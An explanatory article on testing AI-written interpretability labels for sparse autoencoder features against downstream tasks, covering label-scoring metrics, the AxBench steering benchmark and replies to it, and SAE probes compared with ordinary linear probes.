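# Judging AI-generated interpretability findings by whether they improve a measurable task

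## What is being tested, and what counts as passing

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model reaches its outputs by looking inside it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone with the model's files can read every number, but working out what the numbers stand for is difficult. Since about 2023, researchers have passed much of that work to other AI systems. One language model studies another and writes a claim about it, such as "this unit responds to legal language" or "that group of units tracks who is speaking". A finding is a claim of this kind about a model's internals or the causes of its behaviour.

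AI systems can produce millions of findings, most of them in fluent and plausible English, and no team of people can check them all by hand. One proposal is to accept a finding only if it helps with a measurable task more than a low-effort alternative would, and to reject findings that merely sound right.

### From activations to a label

A single neuron, one position in a layer's list of activations, is often hard to explain because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers can record, silence or stimulate a neuron and still learn little. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable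 Features in Language Models*, call this polysemanticity. They hypothesize that it arises because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those mixtures. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activations that go into it. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

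x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction that the SAE learned in training and b is a constant. Training rewards a small reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², and also rewards having few non-zero f's; some versions penalise the size of the f's, others keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. Each entry in this learned dictionary is a feature, and fᵢ measures how strongly feature i fires on a given token. No part of the objective refers to meaning. That a feature stands for one human concept is a hope, which somebody has to check.

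In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. SAEs for larger models have far more features, some of them millions, which is why automatic labels exist.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that produces such labels. They ran an SAE over ten million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token snippets with the active tokens emphasised, and the model wrote a short description. The cost was about $200 per million features.

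One feature in Paulo and colleagues' work fired in "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A model labeled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". A second model received the label with new snippets and had to decide which ones the feature fires on. In their simplified diagram, the second model accepts a snippet about the term "regression" and rejects one about a baritone.

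The label seems good when you read it, but it depends a lot on which snippets were sampled. Paulo and colleagues found that the snippets that activate a feature most strongly produce specific labels that miss its weaker uses, while snippets from the whole activation range sometimes produce labels too broad to be informative. They also found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A label that describes when a feature activates can therefore omit the feature's effect on the model's output.

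### Grounds for believing a label

People accept a feature's label because it looks right, matches what experts had already worked out, or predicts where the feature fires. Agreement with experts is the hardest of these to use at scale, because experts have analysed only a few mechanisms closely and an AI agent may reproduce a published explanation without having found anything in the network.

Prediction tests measure how well a feature's label predicts when the feature activates. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and guesses the feature's activation on every token of some test text. The score is the Pearson correlation r between the guesses and the true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In detection scoring, the scorer judges only whether a whole snippet activates the feature. Fuzzing is a token-level version of detection in which some tokens are marked and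 the scorer judges whether the marks fall where the label implies they should. Detection and fuzzing scores are usually reported as accuracy or area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

The standard warning against trusting explanations because they look right comes from computer vision. A saliency map highlights the pixels in a photograph that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the classifier. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the maps at each stage. Maps from the plain gradient method, which measures how much the class score moves when a pixel is altered, changed as they should. Maps from a popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same however much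 of the network the researchers randomized. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in such a map can therefore wrongly conclude that the network attends to the outline, when the outline comes from the photograph.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied to this result in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that in a picture of a single handwritten digit, the correct map and the map from a random network could both pick out the digit because nothing else is there. So they designed tasks where the right answer lies somewhere specific. In one, each image paired objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave maps that pointed to the relevant object and differed from those of the untrained network. This partly supports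 the method, but it doesn't justify judging maps by eye. Yona and Greenfeld suggest comparing methods on particular tasks instead of trying to rule them out altogether.

Scores for labels have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions they drew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights. In others they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest, and others were Pythia models from before the first training step. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a stable representation.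 A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

On the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the random ones overlapped. The control scored near chance. In small models the trained network scored better, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

When a network has learned nothing, a feature's label probably describes the text. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to fire on one token or a handful. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. They suspect that language already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve or even sharpen. So a label such as "fires on the word *return*" may be accurate for a network that computes nothing of interest.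 They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra there.

A high score sometimes doesn't require reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. The positive snippets are 17 tokens long and nearly always have the feature's peak on the middle token, so that token is marked. In the negative snippets, the middle token is almost never marked. Over 500 features of GPT-2 small, answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. When the marks on the negatives were placed at random, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and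 its lead over the language models was no longer statistically clear. A rule that only counts marks, and so doesn't depend on where they are placed, still reached 0.969.

The labels still carry some information. On natural text cut at random points, where the cue disappears, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends printing every score beside a baseline, the best score that a label-free rule gets on the same items.

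### The downstream test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, took the saliency episode as a reason to look for validation outside interpretability. He argued that controls such as the random network tend to arrive after the illusion they expose, and that each new type of claim needs new ones. Testing an insight on a practical task avoids that delay. He worried that an insight may be illusory, as the saliency maps were, or true but unimportant. His invented example of an unimportant truth is a rounding quirk that makes GPT-2's embedding of one odd phrase very slightly too large, which nobody could ever use for anything. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that solves a problem has at least some claim to matter.

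His test requires a downstream task, a strong baseline and equal resources. A downstream task has a goal that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as "make this model more honest". "Find the circuit for this behaviour" does not qualify, because only an interpretability method could achieve it. The baseline should be the best simple method that exists, which the researcher may not know. Both methods get the same materials. If a method for making a model honest uses a set of examples of honest answers, it should be compared with an instruction to be honest, a prompt containing those examples, and ordinary further training on them.

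Marks gives a cautionary example from his own work. He helped develop SHIFT, a technique that uses SAE features to stop a classifier of professional biographies from relying on gender. He later learned that deleting the gendered words and training on the remaining text works about as well. The critique *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reaches a similar conclusion. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and word deletion fails, SHIFT could be just a more complicated way of deleting words.

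Marks grades comparisons by how much the opponent may do. In a fair fight, everyone works under the same stated limits on data and access, and the task can be a toy one. In a no-holds-barred contest, the opponent may use any means. Against SHIFT, that would include writing new biographies that break the correlation between gender and profession, and Marks expects SHIFT to lose. The most demanding grade is success in the wild, on a problem practitioners actually have. He asks only for fair fights, which he thinks provide most of the validation, and he asks this of only some interpretability researchers. Whether the field should demand more is in dispute, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the focus on downstream metrics "quietly broken".

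The choice of task matters too. In a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that ordinary training on examples will usually win where a problem shows plainly in a model's outputs. He expects interpretability to help where something blocks that route. For example, the model may hold information that its outputs do not reveal. Or every X-ray of pneumonia in the training set may come from one hospital and every healthy one from another, so that more of the same data cannot separate the disease from the hospital. If he is right, losing to ordinary training on an easily observed behaviour is predictable, and is fairly weak evidence that the finding is false.

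### Uplift, and what exactly gets the credit

Uplift is a person's or agent's score with a finding or tool minus their score without it. In an invented example, an AI agent must sort 200 customer-service replies by whether the chatbot made up a company policy. The finding is a label on one of the chatbot's SAE features, "fires when a reply cites a rule that is absent from the documents", and the agent can see the feature's activations. The agent gets the same replies and the same amount of time in every condition.

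| What the agent has | Correct out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 132 | 66% |
| Replies, feature and label | 150 | 75% |
| Replies, feature and a wrong label | 131 | 65.5% |
| Replies and a better prompt | 148 | 74% |

The uplift is 75 − 66 = 9 percentage points. Replacing the label with a wrong one eliminates this gain, so the agent was using the label's content. But a better prompt, the simple baseline, does almost as well. The label's one-point lead over that baseline amounts to two replies out of 200, and is smaller than the standard error of about three points for a score near 75%. The finding looks real but isn't needed for this task.

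The wrong-label row tests a single finding, that a particular feature has a particular meaning. To test SAEs as a method, researchers instead use the whole dictionary on many tasks and compare the average result with the baselines'. SAEs can do worse than the baselines on average even when thousands of individual labels are correct. If researchers try every feature and keep whichever one works, SAEs can also do better than the baselines without the labels contributing anything.

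Averages are also a poor guide to individual labels in the scoring pipelines. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features while changing the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording. For Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 across four corpora. But when they redrew the examples at random from a single corpus, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would produce, or less. The redraw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, compared with less than 7% for the type of SAE. An engineer who chooses a feature to act on because its label scored highest may therefore be choosing largely by chance.

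## Steering: AxBench and the replies to it

Steering a model means changing its activations as it writes in order to change its output. This is the most direct use of a feature's label. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, turning it up should make the model mention the bridge whatever the question. Steering suits the downstream test well because its goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and because it has an obvious, simple alternative, which is to ask the model to talk about the bridge. Since January 2025, researchers have argued over one steering benchmark in particular, AxBench.

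### Adding a direction or clamping a value

The person steering picks a layer and a feature i, then edits the activation x at that layer on each token. The simplest edit adds the feature's direction:

x′ = x + α·m·dᵢ

Here m is the feature's highest recorded activation, and the steering factor α sets the steering strength as a multiple of m. Researchers usually try a range of values for α, some far above 1.

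Clamping fixes the feature's value instead. The SAE encodes x, the researcher overwrites fᵢ with α·m, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The researcher then adds back whatever part of x the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Every other term cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (α·m − fᵢ)·dᵢ

Adding and clamping are identical on any token where the feature is inactive. Where the feature is already active, adding increases its existing value by the steering amount, while clamping replaces that value.

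### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared twelve ways of steering two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini wrote most of these labels. The researchers sampled 500 labels for each of two layers in each model, such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers.

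Some of the methods learn from 72 responses that contain the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 that don't, which are Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. These examples cost under a cent per concept.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of general requests, and generated answers at 14 steering factors. They used five of the instructions to pick the best factor for each concept and method, and the other five to compute the score. The judge, GPT-4o mini, gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I) and whether the text is fluent (F). A single combined rating had worked badly because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

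The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, while their ordinary average is 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In one of the benchmark's printed examples, the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the instruction is to explain natural selection. With the SAE feature turned up, the model described natural selection as a well-attended event and called it "a resounding success". The judge gave 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2. Another method's answer explained natural selection sensibly, using a playground, but the judge gave it 0 for concept, so its score was 0.

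The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1. So if a method averages 0.165, at least five out of six of its answers must have received a zero on one or more ratings.

### The baselines and the results

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include a given concept, and that prompt goes before each instruction. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples, training it to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time.

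Difference-in-means is simpler. It averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, averages them over texts that don't, and subtracts:

w = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then w would be (2, 0), so the concept would show up only along the first axis. Detecting the concept in a new text means measuring how far its activations point along w, and steering means adding a multiple of w to the activations.

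AxBench has a detection task as well as the steering task. Each method scores texts for the presence of a concept, and some of the texts without it are hard cases that use a related word in another sense. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. These are the averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it works from | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
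|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the concept's description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | labelled examples | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, found by its label | the automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, picked with labelled examples | labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

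Steering with SAE features did much worse than prompting and, on average, worse than steering with a difference of two means. Prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 throughout, so the gap was wider on the larger model. The 9B results don't support blaming the low scores on a mismatch between the SAEs and the model. The 2B SAEs were trained on the base model and used to steer the instruction-tuned version, but the 9B SAEs matched the model they steered and did about as badly.

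Wu and colleagues used addition for their main results and found that clamping scored lower, at 0.088 against 0.165. The gap is odd because the two edits are the same wherever a feature is inactive, and most features are inactive on most tokens. In their formula, clamping subtracts the encoder's raw output, before the SAE's cut-off sets small values to zero. If their code does the same, clamping would have changed activations by the wrong amount even where the feature was inactive.

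The detection scores need more caution than the steering scores. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words in the text without looking inside Gemma, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text generated by a language model. A high AUROC is therefore only weak evidence that a method has found how Gemma represents a concept. Every method trained on GPT-4o mini's examples could pick up the same patterns of phrasing, an advantage that the SAE feature found by its label did not have.

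### The labels were on trial too

A steering score in AxBench depends on both the direction the researcher adds and the label the judge reads. Suppose a direction reliably makes the model write about schools, but its automatic label is "the word *primary*". The judge looks for the word, doesn't find it and gives a 0. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions, and they attribute the SAEs' poor scores at least partly to the labels.

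This makes the benchmark more relevant to whether AI-written findings are useful. The finding is a feature paired with a label, which is what a person gets when they search Neuronpedia for something to steer with. The design also favored SAEs in one respect. Every concept came from the SAEs' own lists, so there was always a feature with a matching label. Someone who arrives with their own concept may find none.

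A low score for a feature and its label doesn't show which one failed, but the last row of the table gives a clue. For that row, the researchers ignored the automatic labels and picked, for each concept, the feature whose activations best separated examples with the concept from those without it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a feature that detects the concept better than the one with the matching label. Steering did not improve, so a feature that responds to a concept in a text may do little to produce that concept when amplified.

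### Choosing features by their effect on the output

The first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), builds on that distinction. It separates input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change the tokens it writes. Automatic labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they describe the input side. One input feature in the paper fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately has no clear effect, but turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". One output feature rarely fires on the words it promotes, but turning it up produces a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess.

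To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues start from a technique called the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix gives the tokens that the direction favours, and they keep the top 20. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they run the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up hard, and find which of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. They compute

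(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for that token and subtract the same quantity without steering. The first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that the model now gives to the feature's favourite word. The "hair" feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The calculation takes one run of the model per feature and needs neither examples nor a label.

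They sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of the network, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A few features scored high on both, and these tended to produce words that often accompany the word they respond to most strongly. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

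Arad and colleagues then reran the steering half of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table's rows from Wu and colleagues show their published figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, same rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
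| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The filter accounts for only part of it, multiplying the score of their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest came from the rerun, before any filtering. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because their sample of instructions differed or because the judge is unstable.

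The rerun also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's answers, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2, 0, 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 0, 2, 2. Under AxBench's rule, both answers score 0, and so does the concept. Under the other rule, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the concept scores 1.2, although neither answer both expressed the concept and followed the instruction. Averaging first can never lower a score and often raises it, so comparing the rerun's 0.470 with ReFT-r1's 0.401 is not fair.

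The filter also discards concepts. In the sample across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The filtered average covers only the concepts that remain, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. A user whose concept falls below the threshold has no feature to steer with, but a prompt works for any concept.

Independent work has reproduced some of the gain. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the output-score filter to SAEs they had trained themselves, keeping AxBench's order of averaging. The filter raised the mean steering score from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B. These are gains of 70 to 80%, but the scores are still far below 0.698, the lowest prompting score in AxBench.

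### Replacing the labels

Filtering by output score doesn't use the labels, so it can remove a feature that doesn't steer but can't correct a wrong label. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with new ones built from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts.

They ran Gemma-2-9B over posts from eleven of these sites, on subjects from cooking to law. For each post and feature, they computed the share of tokens on which the feature fired. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the post's tag. For a feature that might stand for baseball, precision is the share of the posts it picks out that are tagged "baseball", and recall is the share of posts with that tag that it picks out. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which they adjusted so that rare and common tags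 are comparable. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each site. They steered by clamping and tried 20 strengths per pair on 20 instructions. They used cross-validation so that they never scored a strength on the same answers they had used to choose it.

Steering with the relabelled features came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites, but prompting still did better. The relabelled features also clearly outperformed 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels on the same benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their method on one layer and seven sites, and the improvement carried over to a layer they had left out.

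The comparison with LoRA gives the SAEs an advantage because the LoRA figure is the published one, from AxBench's harder concepts. LoRA might well have improved with easier concepts too. Prompting improved when the concepts became tags, probably because "baseball" is easier to ask for than "References to rental services and associated equipment". The SAEs lost to prompting in the only comparison that used the same concepts for both methods.

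Jørgensen and Hansen think comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball still has no reason to choose the worse method. Their argument that steering can test whether a feature's label is right is stronger. Of the three ratings, only the concept rating depends on the label, and on that rating the gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed. The remaining gap comes largely from the harm that steering does to the rest of the answer. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for concept and 0 for instruction, so the overall score was 0. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage, of limited use in production. But on their account,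 getting the model to write about China under these conditions is good evidence that the label "China" is right, so the concept rating can support a label even when the overall score is 0.

It is less clear how much of this credit belongs to an AI-written finding. The new labels came from people who tagged their own posts, and an algorithm matched them to features. In one ablation, features picked by the matching procedure steered better than random features even when both groups kept their original Neuronpedia labels, and even without the output-score filter. So some automatic labels were good enough to steer by, and much of the difficulty was identifying them. The procedure identifies them using human-labelled data, although the main attraction of SAEs was that they needed none. It also covers only topics that enough people have tagged.

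The judge is another source of error. With a "training" feature turned up, Gemma drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge rated the concept 0. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, Gemma was asked to reword an ambiguous sentence about a chicken and wrote about a horse, and the judge again gave a 0. Errors like these reduce the score for the whole answer to 0. They probably hurt SAE features more than prompts, since a prompt contains the label's own wording, while a feature may express the same idea through a related word. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence of bias against either method.

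The favourable result, like AxBench, depends on Gemma 2. Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer well on Llama-3.1-8B with a different public set of SAEs.

### Whether a better label score predicts better steering

If label quality matters as much as the second reply suggests, the usual scores for labels should help in choosing an SAE to steer with. Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 SAEs, covering five architectures at six levels of sparsity for each of the three models. Their interpretability score was a language model's accuracy at detection scoring, averaged over 100 features per SAE. For the steering score, they ran a version of AxBench on the same features.

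They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of the 90 SAEs by interpretability score and by steering performance. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

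Even that may overstate the link. Sparser SAEs tend to have better label scores, and if they also steer better, the two scores will correlate even if neither depends on the other. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.165, with an interval that includes zero. It was highest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative among those with more than 500. The steering judge also reads the same automatic label that the interpretability score grades, so a bad label lowers both scores. That alone should produce some agreement.

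The correlation is between averages over whole SAEs, so it can help an engineer choose between two SAEs but doesn't directly show which of two features to turn up. Wang and colleagues propose Δ Token Confidence for choosing features. They run a neutral prompt with and without the feature turned up tenfold, and compare the negative natural logarithm of the top token's probability. If steering moves that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the value falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They keep the features with the largest changes in either direction. This check ignores the feature's label and, unlike the output score, ignores which token the feature promotes.

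Features selected in this way scored 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289 on the three models, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for the output-score filter. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52%, but the averages in their paper give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Some of the improvement probably also comes from the selection method. They formed several candidate sets for each SAE, some with only a few features, and kept whichever set steered best, which favours sets that scored well by chance.

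Their most striking claim is that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the features that steer best. The evidence is a correlation of −0.069, whose interval includes zero. But they correlate the interpretability score with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, which tends to be smaller when the starting score is higher. For example, an SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.45 gains only 125%, even though it steers better both before and after selection. Since SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to start higher, their percentage gains would be low even if they still steered better. Correlating interpretability scores with steering scores after selection would test the claim directly.

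## Probing: sparse features against ordinary linear probes

Probing uses a model's activations to detect something about the text it is reading, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime. If an SAE feature stands for one concept, it should work as a ready-made detector for that concept. AxBench's detection scores had already suggested that SAE features might not work well this way, though on texts that a simple word count could sort almost as well. In early 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers tested SAE features on harder data.

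### Dense probes and SAE probes

A linear probe takes one activation vector x, often the one at the last token of a text, and computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so that p can be used as the probability that the text has the property. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples by logistic regression. Such a probe is also called a dense probe because it gives a weight to every one of the several thousand numbers in x.

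An SAE probe passes x through the SAE's encoder first and puts its weights on features instead. An SAE can have a million features, so the researcher keeps only a few. For each feature i they compute

gapᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over positive examples − mean of fᵢ over negative examples|

and train on the k features with the largest gaps. When k is 1, the probe is a single feature with a cut-off.

An SAE never reconstructs x perfectly, so its features carry less information than x does, and a dense probe should do better when clean data is plentiful. Researchers hoped SAE probes would do better when data is poor. With only 20 labelled examples, very many settings of a dense probe's thousands of weights separate the examples perfectly, most by coincidence. A probe with 16 weights on 16 meaningful concepts has less room for that. It should also have less room to fit wrong labels or an overwhelming majority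 class, and if it relies on the concept and not on incidental wording, it should still work when the wording changes. However, choosing those 16 features from a million using only 20 examples makes coincidental fits possible again.

### Adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They probed Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using public SAEs for both. Their baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They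 tried ten settings of each method.

The researchers called their design the "quiver of arrows". It models a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and uses the one that scores best. They made this selection once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, then compared the two winners' AUROC on held-out test data. Adding a method can lower the test score. In a hypothetical case, the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner picks the SAE probe, and the test AUROC is 0.02 lower than it would have been with the baseline.

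Under ordinary conditions, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tested the four conditions that should have favoured SAEs.

| Condition | What they varied | What they compared | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolkit with and without SAE probes | no meaningful gain |
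| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | toolkit with and without SAE probes | no meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | translated or altered test texts, 8 datasets | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

The last two rows use a direct comparison because their validation data are corrupted or unlike the test data, so they can't guide a choice. In the rows that use the toolkit, the SAE probes were picked on as many as 40 datasets, but picking them didn't help.

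The main weakness of the design is that it probes every task at one layer, the one where the baselines did best on average. A commenter on the project's later summary argued that even an ideal SAE, with every feature clean and nothing missing, could lose to the baselines. The model might not represent a given concept as a single direction at that layer, or might build it from more features than k allows. A dense probe can still perform adequately by using many weakly related directions. Another commenter accepted the point about the layer but doubted that it would change much.

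### What the labels contributed

Those comparisons test the SAE's dictionary as a different set of inputs for a classifier, without anyone reading the feature labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran experiments that depended on AI-written labels, and these bear more directly on whether AI-generated findings are useful.

In one experiment, researchers tried to repair SAE probes that failed on shifted data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled a probe's top eight features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance to the task, putting suspected coincidences last. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", o1 put "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another. On a third task, picking out politicians among historical figures, AUROC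 changed by 0.077. This must have been a drop, because the researchers commented that the task needs all eight features. The gains on the other two tasks were small compared with the drop the shift had caused.

The living-room case shows why. The feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English data and 0.64 on the shifted data, where the texts were in French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French. Most readers would accept the label "mentions of living rooms", and it would probably predict the feature's activity well on English text. But it leaves out the language restriction, which someone using the feature as a detector needs to know.

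Other labels were plainly wrong. The feature that best identified places in Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989, was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for an Italy detector would have missed it.

### Successes that a baseline matched

The most encouraging results came from using SAE features to inspect the datasets themselves. The CoLA dataset contains English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and on inspection the labels were often wrong in these cases. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. (In the dataset's original validation, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.) But ordinary logistic regression also found the same kind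 of mislabelled sentence.

The single feature still beat the dense logistic regression probe by a wide margin on the sentences that the vote judged mislabelled. SAEs were meant to bring this benefit, since a single feature has almost no capacity to learn wrong labels. But the two probes were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

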